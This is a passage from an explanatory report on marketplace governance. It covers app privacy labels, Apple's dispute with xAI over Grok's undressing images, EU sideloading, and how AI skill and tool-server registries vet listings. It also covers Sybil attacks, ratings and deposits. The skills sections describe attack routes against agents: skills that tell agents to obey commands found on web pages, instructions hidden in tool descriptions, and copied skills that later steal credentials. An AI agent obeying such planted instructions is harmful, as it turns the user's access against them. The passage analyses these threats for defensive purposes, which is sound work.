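*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for 5,102 iPhone apps and found that 3,423 (67%) didn't match their labels. The sample favored apps likely to be interesting, such as those that use sensitive functions of the phone, so the rate for the whole store was probably lower. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested 324 apps for the Vision Pro, Apple's headset, for 20 minutes each and compared their traffic with the label, the privacy policy, and a machine-readable file that Apple uses in review. At least one of these was wrong or incomplete for 188 apps (58% of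 the total, and 76% of the 247 that sent any traffic). For 64 apps, the developer had used the label to deny collecting data that the app did collect. Apple reproduced the findings.

*PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a measurement of more than 100,000 apps available in both Apple's and Google's stores, which found that 60% had different privacy declarations in the two stores. Some of these apps may really behave differently on the two kinds of phone, but most probably don't, which suggests that many of the declarations are inaccurate.

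Few of these developers seem to have been lying. Most of the undisclosed traffic that Xiong and colleagues found came from other companies' ready-made components for jobs such as analytics and advertising. The researchers contacted the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Two developers agreed to improve their disclosures, and four had relied on what the component's supplier told them. But when Xiao and colleagues examined 18 suppliers' guides to filling in the label, they found 14 wrong, incomplete or vague. The bicycle shop's agent is in a similar position. Firm A can describe its own software honestly and still be wrong about the whole purchase, because it doesn't know what firms B and C do with the data.

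More encouragingly, Xiong and colleagues never saw an app in the headset study transmit raw readings from the cameras or the eye and hand sensors, even though dozens of apps had code to request sensor data. Apple's operating system handles those inputs and gives apps the more sensitive ones only under restricted conditions and with the user's permission. Twenty minutes of traffic can't prove that no app ever leaks them. Still, the rule Apple built into the device held up far better than the rule that relied on developers to describe themselves accurately.

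### Grok and the problem of the powerful developer

Most of the nudify apps came from small developers, whom a store can remove without losing much. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a harder case. It began offering image editing to all users in December 2025, and by January people were using it on a huge scale to undress women and sometimes children in photographs, often publicly on X, Musk's social network.

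Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Musk fixed the problem. They complained that the stores had acted much faster against apps that let users report sightings of immigration agents (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Apple removed one of these apps, ICEBlock, in October 2025 after the US attorney general demanded it, and Google told NPR (2025) that it had removed similar apps for breaking its policies.

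X and Grok stayed in both stores, but Apple pressed for changes to both apps. It explained its actions in a letter to the senators, which NBC News later obtained and The Next Web describes in *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple found that both apps broke its rules and asked for a plan to moderate content. It rejected xAI's first update as inadequate. After another round, it accepted the changes to X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove Grok from the store. It approved a later version as substantially improved. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the new restrictions.

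One can defend Apple's approach because removal would have left Grok available on the web, while the threat of removal got xAI to change the product. In TTP's tests that spring, the Grok app blocked every attempt to undress a woman in a photograph. Apple also warned some of the small developers on TTP's January list, so powerful companies were not the only ones given a chance to fix their apps.

But both apps stayed available while Apple negotiated, and the public learned of the threat only because someone obtained the letter. The seriousness of the harm also doesn't easily explain why Apple treated ICEBlock differently. The difference more likely came from who was applying pressure and how much Apple stood to lose by resisting, though two cases aren't enough to prove this.

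Fixing the Grok app also didn't fix every app that used xAI's technology. Apple's reviewers had dealt with xAI at length, but one of its customers was selling the same capability under another name. In the same round of tests, TTP found that this customer's chatbot, which relied on Grok for images, produced a topless picture of a woman from an ordinary photograph. The chatbot's developer said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened his settings.

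On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes their AI business as saying that it tightened protections promptly and that people who misuse the tool should be prosecuted. Grok was still in the app stores in early December.

### When installation opens up

Much of this power depends on users having no other source of apps, which is no longer the case in the European Union. The Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest digital platforms, led Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones there from March 2024. Apple still examines every app in those stores, in a process it calls notarisation. Automated scans and human reviewers check for malware, false descriptions, hidden collection of private data and risks of physical harm, but not for breaches of Apple's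 rules on taste.

In February 2025 AltStore PAL, a rival to Apple's App Store, began to offer Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornographic videos. Apple had notarised the app, but said that EU rules had left it no choice and that it would never allow such an app in its own store.

Android is moving in the opposite direction, from an open system towards a more controlled one. Google has always let users install apps from outside its Play Store, and relies on Play Protect to catch the dangerous ones. Google reports that one part of Play Protect blocked 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025, involving 872,000 different apps. In August 2025, Google also announced a plan for certified Android phones to block apps from developers who had not verified their identity. The plan would start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand from 2027. After protests, Google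 promised a way for experienced users to override the block, and a lighter form of registration for students and hobbyists who share apps with only a few devices.

Verification establishes a developer's identity without judging the app. A verified developer can still distribute a nudify app outside Google Play, but if Google bans her for malware, she can't simply return under a new name.

| Rule | Apple's App Store | Rival iPhone store in the EU | Android app from outside Google Play |
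|---|---|---|---|
| No malware | Apple's full review | Notarisation | Play Protect scans on the phone |
| No access to camera or location without permission | Operating system | Operating system | Operating system |
| Developer must be identifiable | Apple account | Apple account | Verification, where Google requires it |
| No pornography | Apple forbids it | Each store decides | Whoever distributes the app decides |

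The rules that still apply across stores are mostly minimum rules, and they apply because Apple or Google enforces them on the device. Each store decides how to handle contested values. That is reasonable for pornography, which many adults want and others can avoid, but it works badly for nudify apps, because the person in the photograph has no say in which store the user chooses.

A check on the device that can stop malware from every store could also be used to block other software. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, objected that verification would give Google power over software that Google doesn't distribute. The ICEBlock case suggests why that could matter. A government that wants an app removed has an easier time if one company can block it everywhere.

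Agents could have something similar for the skills they install, but the bicycle shop's agent uses firm B's research service without installing it. The agent sends a request directly to B's computers, with no phone maker in between. The closest equivalent to the phone is the agent. Firm A could program it to refuse any service that a trusted checker hasn't approved, much as an iPhone refuses unsigned software. That would protect A's customers, but it would put pressure on B only if most buyers used agents with the same restriction.

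## How registries of AI skills and tool servers vet what they list

If firm A wanted its agent to use only approved services, someone would first have to approve them. The closest candidates are the registries that list tool servers and skills (instruction packages that agents load). Several registries already scan what they list. Their scanners catch a good deal of ordinary malware but rarely agree about subtler problems, and much of what the registries approve can change afterwards.

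### What a skill can do once installed

Suppose the bicycle-shop owner installs a skill that chases customers for unpaid invoices. She only has to copy a folder to the place where her agent looks for skills. The skill gets no account or password of its own, but her agent can already read her email, open her files and log in to her bank, and it will now follow the skill's instructions with all of that access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a grant of authority, in which the skill gains the right to direct the agent without adding to the agent's privileges.

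The list of tools in a skill's header grants access but doesn't limit it, unlike phone permissions, which stop an app from using the camera until the user agrees. In at least one major agent, the list removes the confirmation prompts for the tools it names and leaves every other tool available. The skill's author writes the list, nobody checks it against the rest of the skill, and it has no entry for reading passwords and other credentials.

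Reviewers also find written instructions harder to judge than code. A virus scanner can recognise a program that resembles known malware, but plain English has no signature for it to match. OpenClaw, which makes an open-source agent, acknowledged this when it introduced virus scanning for skills in early 2026. The instruction "Send a copy of each invoice to this address" is sensible if the address belongs to the user's accountant but theft if it belongs to a stranger, so a reviewer has to know what the user expects to judge it.

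Some dangerous skills contain no harmful code for a reviewer to find. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes skills that tell an agent to follow any commands it finds on a web page. Whoever writes the page then controls the agent, even though the skill's author meant well.

### From submission to verdict on ClawHub

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry. OpenClaw says attackers tried to publish malware there as soon as it opened. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. ClawHub has since built a review process, which worked roughly like this in late November 2026.

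When a publisher uploads a skill to ClawHub, the registry checks that the publisher may use the account name and that the files are valid. It then stores the release as pending, so nobody can find or install it yet. Two outside scanners examine it. SkillSpector, from Nvidia, looks for hidden instructions, excessive powers, and differences between what the skill claims to do and what it does. A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent, searches the instructions for patterns that attackers could exploit. Neither scanner can block a release. ClawHub's own AI reviewer, ClawScan, gives a verdict based on their findings, the files, the requested permissions and the publisher's explanations.

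OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says the reviewer mainly checks a skill for coherence, meaning that its name, description, requested access and contents fit what a user would reasonably expect. A powerful skill can pass if it discloses that power and needs it for the job.

If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. For less serious concerns, it uses the labels "Review" and "Warn" and leaves the decision to the user. After publication, users can report a skill and staff can hide it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* adds that ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, and may act against an account automatically if the signs persist after a warning. A banned publisher can appeal.

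Two studies disagree about whether review comes before publication. Koc and colleagues, using data from 31 May 2026, describe a review that every skill passes before it enters the catalogue. Pandey and colleagues, who scanned skills in July and August 2026, found no mention of mandatory pre-publication review in ClawHub's documentation.

In early 2026, OpenClaw's virus scan ran after publication, and a suspicious skill stayed available with a warning. By May, OpenClaw was hiding new plugin packages until review finished. But in early July, OpenClaw's *Publishing* still told publishers in general only that new releases "may" stay out of normal installation until review was complete. The 25 November version makes the hold automatic for both skills and plugins. Pandey and colleagues were therefore right about the documented rules in midsummer, and the firm rule for skills appeared between early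 July and late November.

Data published by Koc and colleagues also suggest that the gate was not strictly enforced in May. Of the public skills in their snapshot, 1,580 had no virus scan result and 206 had been judged malicious. Some of these skills may have entered the catalogue before the gate existed.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

Koc and colleagues collected the latest public version of each of 67,453 skills and compared the results of the three scanners that ClawHub used at the time: VirusTotal, SkillSpector and one they call static analysis. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. Static analysis searches the text and code for dangerous patterns without running anything. The last two columns of the table use ClawScan's verdicts.

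| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 25,504 "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of the 206 "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, a little over half of the catalogue. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the catalogue.

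The 81.9% figure overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector raised about nine in ten of the flags raised by only one scanner, because it comments on nearly half of all skills and its comments are advisory. But the other two scanners also overlap little, even though they flag similar numbers of skills. One or the other flagged 9,073 skills, and both flagged only 586.

The scanners disagree because they check different things. Antivirus engines find known malware in the files that come with a skill, while SkillSpector mostly assesses what the instructions could lead an agent to do. Neither approach is enough for a verdict. ClawScan judged 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, using evidence such as where the skill came from. SkillSpector also warned of data leaving the user's computer in about 3% of the skills that ClawScan judged clean and 4% of the suspicious ones. Such a warning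 is of little use to a reviewer, because legitimate skills, such as email summarisers, may also need to send data.

No human determined which verdicts were correct, so the study measures agreement, not accuracy. An AI model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced ClawScan's verdicts after seeing the scanners' findings. Koc and colleagues work for OpenClaw's foundation and Nvidia, which make two of the tools studied.

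Even so, the figures rule out the simplest policies. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove half of ClawHub's catalogue and still admit those 50 malicious skills, while blocking only the skills that all three flagged would stop almost nothing. VirusTotal, which flagged nearly three-quarters of the malicious skills in May, no longer appears in ClawHub's public audit. If ClawHub has dropped it altogether, A.I.G or ClawScan must now catch the malicious skills that VirusTotal used to flag.

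### How many skills are bad

Estimates range from a few per cent to more than a quarter, depending mainly on what researchers count.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of these figures, with at least one vulnerability found in 26.1% of the skills analysed. The researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short entries and dead links, then analysed the remaining 31,132 with a scanner that combined pattern-matching with an AI classifier.

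Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malware, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intends it, so the quarter of skills they count as vulnerable aren't necessarily malicious. Their scanner can't reliably distinguish the three. A skill that doesn't specify the exact version of other software it uses counts as vulnerable, at low severity. High-severity patterns, which Liu and colleagues consider strong signs of malice, appeared in 5.2% of skills.

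Judged against the researchers' hand-assigned labels, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the false flags and misses roughly cancel out and the true share is about 27%, and these errors affect the result far less than the definition does.

Gandhi and colleagues used a stricter standard. They scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contained any. Three analysts checked the 59 findings and confirmed 53, and the researchers built a working attack for each confirmed weakness. That is about one confirmed weakness for every 30 skills. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these were popular skills and the scanner may have missed some flaws. But demonstrably exploitable flaws seem to be much rarer than patterns that look risky.

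Pandey and colleagues tried to distinguish malicious skills from those that are merely powerful. They collected 3,947 listings from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, had an AI model read every file, and ran all but three of the skills in an isolated test environment. They judged 338 of the 6,309 listings (5.4%) malicious or suspicious. Reading the files raised 303 threat flags and running the skills raised 44, but only 11 listings received both. A single run exercises only a few of the things a skill can do, so running a skill can't replace reading it.

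To check for missed threats, the researchers read 140 of the apparently harmless listings in full and found none. That puts the share of missed threats among such listings below about 2.1%, with 95% confidence, which could still mean about 125 undetected threats in the sample. The researchers had not finished checking the 338 flagged listings by hand, so the number of false alarms is unknown. When they scanned 89 listings a second time, 16% of the verdicts changed. Metano Labs, which ran the study, has a considerable interest in its conclusions because it built and operates the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner.

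### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even a good scanner produces many false alarms when most listings are harmless. Suppose 3,000 of a registry's 60,000 listings (5%) are bad. Its scanner detects 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

- It catches 0.90 × 3,000 = 2,700 bad listings and misses 300.
- It also flags 0.05 × 57,000 = 2,850 good ones.
- Of its 5,550 flags, 51% fall on innocent publishers.

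These numbers are invented, but real scanners have broadly similar ones. Gandhi and colleagues tested their own scanner and several others on a public benchmark of labelled skills. The table applies the rates from a 556-case subset to the same imaginary registry.

| Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad listings missed | Good listings flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
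| Illustration | 90% | 5% | 300 | 2,850 | 51% |
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 95.9% | 4.22% | 123 | 2,405 | 46% |
| SkillSieve | 55.4% | 0.60% | 1,339 | 342 | 17% |

SkillSieve rarely flags a harmless listing, but it would miss more than a thousand bad ones. A registry has to choose between these errors. The benchmark probably overstates every scanner's accuracy, because it consists mainly of deliberately malicious skills, while real catalogues contain many borderline ones.

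The proportion of bad listings matters as much as the quality of the scanner. ClawScan classified 0.3% of the skills in its catalogue as malicious. If that were the true rate in the imaginary registry, the illustrative scanner would flag 162 bad listings and 2,991 good ones, so 95% of its flags would be wrong.

OpenClaw reports that ClawHub scans thousands of releases a day, and someone has to review the ones that are flagged. If 2,000 of the releases were harmless and 5% of those were wrongly flagged, staff would have 100 false alarms to review each day. This workload helps explain why ClawHub gives the final judgment to an AI model. The model's errors matter more as a result, because few people will ever look at the cases it decides.

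### Powers that nobody declares

A skill can be dangerous even if its author is honest, and Pandey and colleagues found this to be the more common problem. Half of the listings they examined showed evidence that they could run commands on the user's computer. About 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. Among the listings with the most extensive access, 1,306 had been judged harmless and 315 had been flagged, so a registry that screens only for malicious authors would approve most of them.

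Users learn little about what a skill can access before they install it. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. Of these, 59% left out at least one kind of access that the skill could use, and 39% listed some kind it didn't need. Omissions mislead the reviewer, though the agent will still ask the user before it uses an undeclared tool. Declaring unneeded access switches off prompts that might have protected the user.

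The labels on phone apps are often inaccurate too, but phones enforce some permissions. Pandey and colleagues propose that registries stop relying on skill authors and work out each skill's powers from its files, with human reviewers concentrating on dangerous combinations of powers. In their sample, 397 listings could both reach credentials and send data out, few enough for people to read. The researchers haven't tested whether such a system would work. It would still examine each skill separately, so it could miss harm that arises when safe skills interact.

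These figures can't show which marketplace is safer. Skillsmp had a higher rate than ClawHub on a slightly broader measure of threat (6.6% to 3.6%), but ClawHub did worse on a measure of risky access (65.6% to 39.0%).

We can learn little about security from either comparison. The researchers selected skillsmp listings by stars and ClawHub listings by downloads, and deliberately left out the most and least popular skills. When they added more ClawHub listings to the sample, ClawHub's threat rate fell from 6.3% to 3.6%, though its policy hadn't changed. One publisher accounted for 266 of the listings, which could distort the results for a whole marketplace. Skills that contain only writing advice or reference notes can hardly do anything, so a catalogue with many of them will look safer even if its owner vets the rest badly. A fair comparison would require data on what people submitted to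 each marketplace and what each one rejected.

### Approval covers one version

ClawHub checks the exact files a publisher uploads, and checks each new version again. But many skills also rely on software that someone else maintains and stores elsewhere. An author can pin such a dependency by naming the exact version to use. Without a pin, the agent may fetch the current version, even if no reviewer has seen it.

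Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of their 2,871 listings with dependencies (99%) left at least one unpinned. Most authors probably do this out of convenience, and it lets fixes arrive automatically. But it also lets a harmless skill become harmful without any action by its author or any change to its files. For 75 listings, an outsider might be able to take over the address of a dependency.

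Sometimes a skill's own author makes it malicious after publishing it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security firm Zenity Labs found in 2026 on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers published copies of existing skills. The copies were harmless until they had gained a following, then began to steal passwords and access keys. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, but the number of victims is unknown because that figure doesn't count separate users.

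Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity reported them, but people who had already installed them had to delete their copies by hand. Apple can stop an app from opening on phones that already have it. A registry can't disable a skill folder that a user has copied unless the agent's maker builds in that ability.

### Tool servers

These difficulties are greater for tool servers that run on the supplier's computers, as firm C's does, because a registry can't scan a program it never receives. Amazon's Alexa, whose voice apps are also called skills, had a similar problem years ago. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills that found weak vetting and changes to the underlying software after approval.

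Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. Four of these registries only link to software hosted elsewhere. Li and Gao found that such registries don't keep checking who owns the destination, so if the original owner loses control of a server, its listing can lead users to someone else's. They scanned the servers from these four registries and found 833 with flaws that an attacker could exploit and 18 with suspicious descriptions. These counts are not out of all 67,057 servers, because they didn't scan the other two registries this way.

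Agents read tool descriptions to decide which tool to use, so a supplier can hide instructions in a description. Li and Gao tested four popular programs that connect AI models to tool servers and found that the programs carried out the model's choice of tool without checking it independently. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this kind of manipulation in 5.5% of servers. That result is so different from the figure of 18 servers that the two studies can hardly have counted the same thing. As with skills, there is no agreed definition of a threat yet, so registries that advertise how many threats they have found may be counting quite different things.

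### Who gets the scan

Some suppliers scan add-ons only for their larger customers. Companies on Anthropic's Team plan, which is for groups of 2 to 150 people, can use a marketplace of skills and other add-ons for Claude. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic began scanning those add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan. Other customers are advised to read the code themselves.

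The Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats. A bicycle shop with four employees could subscribe to the Team plan and install the same add-ons as a bank, but to have those add-ons scanned, it would have to pay for 16 seats it doesn't need. The shop is also less likely to have anyone who can read the code. A bad add-on that the bank's scan catches may therefore keep spreading among small firms, unless Anthropic uses what it learns from large customers to protect small ones.

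### Do malware scanners say anything about values?

A virus scanner enforces a minimum rule that almost everyone accepts, such as a ban on stealing passwords. It does not screen for pornography, surveillance or flattery, and it can pass a skill that generates fake reviews if the code itself has no flaws.

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, which sets the rules for ClawHub, forbids explicit sexual content, fake engagement, covert monitoring, face swaps meant to mislead, and tools that spend money without clear human approval. The official registry for tool servers, however, permits adult content and leaves stricter rules to others. ClawHub's rules therefore combine minimum standards with its own preferences about what to host.

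To apply them, a reviewer has to understand what a skill is for, which an AI reviewer can do and antivirus software can't. Koc and colleagues describe a browser skill that openly promised to get past websites' defences against bots. ClawScan classed it as malicious, although the likely victims were the websites and the person installing it might have been happy with it. Koc and colleagues compare this to the way Microsoft treats some unwanted software as a policy matter, separate from malware.

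The coherence test checks only whether a skill is described accurately and takes no more access than it needs, requirements few people would object to. It can catch an invoice skill that secretly copies the owner's contacts. An accurately described face-swap skill passes, so only the separate content rules can keep it out.

The same question affects the threat figures. Pandey and colleagues found that openly published hacking tools were the largest group of threats, making up about a third of the listings with any sign of one. These tools have legitimate uses, and the researchers consider it a policy question whether a marketplace should list them. Someone who thinks it should would put the rate of bad listings well below 5.4%.

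The researchers looked for security problems, so their measurements don't show how well ClawHub's rules on sex, impersonation or surveillance work. Research on earlier catalogues gives some reason to doubt that those rules work well. Liu and colleagues cite research on misuse of OpenAI's GPT Store, which lists customised versions of ChatGPT, and Koc and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT's older plugins that raised concerns about privacy and safety. To measure how many forbidden skills get onto ClawHub, somebody would have to search for them and try them out, as the Tech Transparency Project did with nudify apps.

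If ClawHub rejects a skill, its publisher can still put the same folder in a public code repository, and marketplaces such as skillsmp collect skills from these repositories.

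## Identity, reputation and deposits

ClawHub can reject skills and ban publishers, but a ban applies to an account. If a banned publisher can open a new account in ten minutes, it loses only that time and any goodwill it had earned under the old name. Similarly, if firm B sells the bicycle-shop owner an invented solvency report and firm A's agent refuses to hire it again, B can put up a new website with a new Agent Card and apply for the next job as an apparently new firm.

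A ban deters a supplier only as much as the supplier values the identity it would lose. A market can raise that value by making identities hard to replace, letting suppliers build reputations, or holding a deposit from them.

### Telling two strangers apart

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. A banned supplier can return under a new name each time, and a supplier that wants good reviews can invent many reviewers at once. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that an open network can't rule out such attacks without some authority to vouch for identities, except under conditions that no large network meets.

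Douceur considers a computer whose only information about other computers comes from their messages. To check that two names belong to two machines, it can set each name a task that one machine can't do twice at once, such as a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members, and a harder puzzle would shut out the weakest member first. The tests must also run at the same time, or one ordinary computer could finish a puzzle, take a new name and start on the next.

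The network could instead admit a newcomer once enough existing members vouch for it. If ten members are enough, an attacker with ten names in the network can admit as many more as it likes. In a network of 1,000 honest members who run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one ordinary computer could get ten members to vouch for each of 100 names.

Suppliers join an open marketplace at different times and with very unequal resources, so some authority has to vouch for their identities, though it needn't be a government. Douceur counts internet addresses as a hidden form of central identification, because a central body hands them out. The official MCP Registry similarly makes publishers prove that they control a name, such as a web domain. This prevents publishers from impersonating each other, but one publisher can still buy fifty domains. According to *A Survey of Solutions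 to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity, and in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive.

The theorem covers what is possible, whether or not it is profitable. At Apple's price of $99 each, a thousand developer accounts would cost $99,000 a year, which is a lot to pay for flattering reviews but not for access to a bank's customers.

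### Why newcomers have to pay

Honest dealing can survive when names are free, but some of the gains from cooperation are lost. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates this loss in a model where players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

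With permanent names, players can trust everybody at first and punish a cheat in the next round, which makes cheating unprofitable. If names are free, however, a cheat can collect a payoff of 2, drop the name and come back as a newcomer. Established players can't tell returning cheats from genuine newcomers. They therefore have to treat all newcomers badly some of the time, so that a cheat loses at least as much by starting again as it gained by cheating.

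One alternative is to welcome newcomers but have everyone stop cooperating after the first offence. That works only if nobody ever makes a mistake, and a single malicious player could end all trade. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers pay. If a fraction α of players leaves each round, the best average payoff is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 for full cooperation. If a tenth of players leave each round, the loss is about 5%, or roughly half a round's earnings for each player over an average stay of ten rounds.

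Newcomers often have to accept worse terms than established traders, and these terms vary between markets. People who traded *Magic* cards online expected the trader without a reputation to send a card first. eBay sellers sometimes waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. A new research service might have to charge less, or wait to be paid until the buyer has checked the report.

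A market could charge an entry fee instead and treat newcomers well from then on. But suppliers differ in wealth, so a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude poor suppliers who would have been honest.

### What a good name is worth

eBay was an early large test of whether ratings could support trade between strangers. Buyers and sellers could comment on each other after each sale, and many of them cared a great deal about the result. Friedman and Resnick mention a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid, with a request not to leave a negative comment.

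In a controlled experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and three colleagues measured what such a record was worth. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for the lots sold under his usual name. In a second experiment, one or two negative ratings made no clear difference to what buyers would pay a new seller.

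An 8% premium is useful to an honest seller but doesn't deter a large fraud. If a seller expects to make $10,000 of sales while building a reputation under a new name, starting again costs at most about $800 in lost premiums. A $2,000 fraud would still be profitable, even if the victim were certain to notice and tell everyone.

Ratings also leave out many bad experiences. In a sample of eBay sales from 1999, about 99% of buyers' ratings were positive. Some buyers kept quiet because they feared the seller would retaliate. eBay's founder publicly urged users to leave negative comments when sellers deserved them, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

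### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is an attempt to give AI agents a shared identity and reputation system without a company in charge. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it as an addition to the A2A protocol. It went live on 29 January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it, its Reputation Registry stores ratings, and its Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. De Rossi and colleagues wanted security to match the stakes, with customer ratings for ordering a pizza and stronger checks for a medical diagnosis.

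Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
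| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a valid file that listed any service. Another study, cited in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), also found many registrations and little activity. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) examined the first 10,000 agents, which all appeared within eight hours, and could read the descriptions of only 72. When Liu recorded who owned them, 394 wallets held all 10,000.

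A concentration of registrations or ratings in a few addresses doesn't prove fraud. Some platforms register agents in bulk and pass them on to their users, and one passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 agents it registered on Base. Liu found that a single address had written 645 of the 980 ratings of those first agents, but an automated service that checks whether agents are online could legitimately produce a pattern like that. The Sybil flags in the table are also inferred from patterns of behaviour.

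The ratings would be hard to rely on even if every reviewer were genuine. Some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label, and several hundred "ratings" on Base are revenue figures. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average, with almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that one extreme rating could bring its score to zero.

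The registry stops owners from rating their own agents from the same address, but it doesn't require reviewers to put down a deposit or show that they ever hired the agent. The August 2025 draft was stricter because it required the supplier to authorise a customer's feedback when accepting the job. That would have blocked reviews from people the supplier had never worked for, but not from fake customers the supplier had set up itself.

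The ERC-8004 registry is meant to supply raw ratings. Its specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves specialised services to decide which reviewers should count. But Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. A buyer can also acquire a good record without earning it, because an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings stay with the token.

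### How large a deposit has to be

A market that can't trust a supplier's name can hold its money. Let g be what a supplier gains by cheating, p the probability that someone catches it and proves the case, and B the deposit it then forfeits. If it keeps the gain either way, cheating is worth g − pB on average. A risk-neutral supplier, one that cares only about average profit, has no reason to cheat when pB ≥ g, or

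B ≥ g/p.

If g is $1,000 and p is 0.2, the deposit must be at least $5,000. If the supplier also has to return the gain when caught, $4,000 is enough.

The required deposit grows quickly as detection becomes rarer. If only one fraud in a hundred is detected, the deposit must be $100,000. Detection may well be that rare for research services, since the shop owner might not learn that her solvency report was invented unless the parts supplier went bankrupt. A program can also serve many customers at once. If it cheats 100 of them before anyone complains, it gains $100,000, and the deposit must cover that sum even if detection is then certain.

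The formula compares the deposit with the cheat's gain, not the victim's loss. A deposit set this way is enough to deter calculated fraud, but not carelessness. Suppose a $500 check would reduce the chance of a $1 million accident by one percentage point. The check is worth $10,000 to the people at risk, but if the supplier can lose only its $5,000 deposit, the check reduces its own expected loss by at most $50. A saboteur who wants to cause the accident may be willing to lose the $5,000.

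Then there is the judge. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to deposits on one point: anyone can collect a fee, but some authority has to decide when a supplier has forfeited its deposit. Let f be the probability that this authority wrongly punishes an honest job. Cheating now raises the risk of punishment only from f to p, so the condition becomes B ≥ g/(p − f). With g and p as before:

| Honest jobs wrongly punished | Deposit needed | Average loss per honest job |
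|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | $0 |
| 2% | $5,556 | $111 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% | No deposit works | – |

If the judge's error rate is 10%, honest suppliers lose as much on an average job as a cheat would gain, so most honest suppliers would leave. At 20%, the judge is no more likely to punish a cheat than an honest supplier, so a larger deposit raises the expected loss equally for both and does nothing more to discourage cheating.

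Deposits therefore suit work that a judge can check exactly. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a developer describes a system called AgentChain in which a worker locks up a deposit before returning the result of a computation. Anyone can dispute the result. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step, which takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This could settle whether a program did its arithmetic correctly, but not whether a solvency report gave a fair picture of the company, because that can't be tested at any single step. ERC-8004's Validation Registry was meant to support deposit-backed checks like this, but as of May 2026 it wasn't running on any of the three blockchains.

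### What an agent's ID proves

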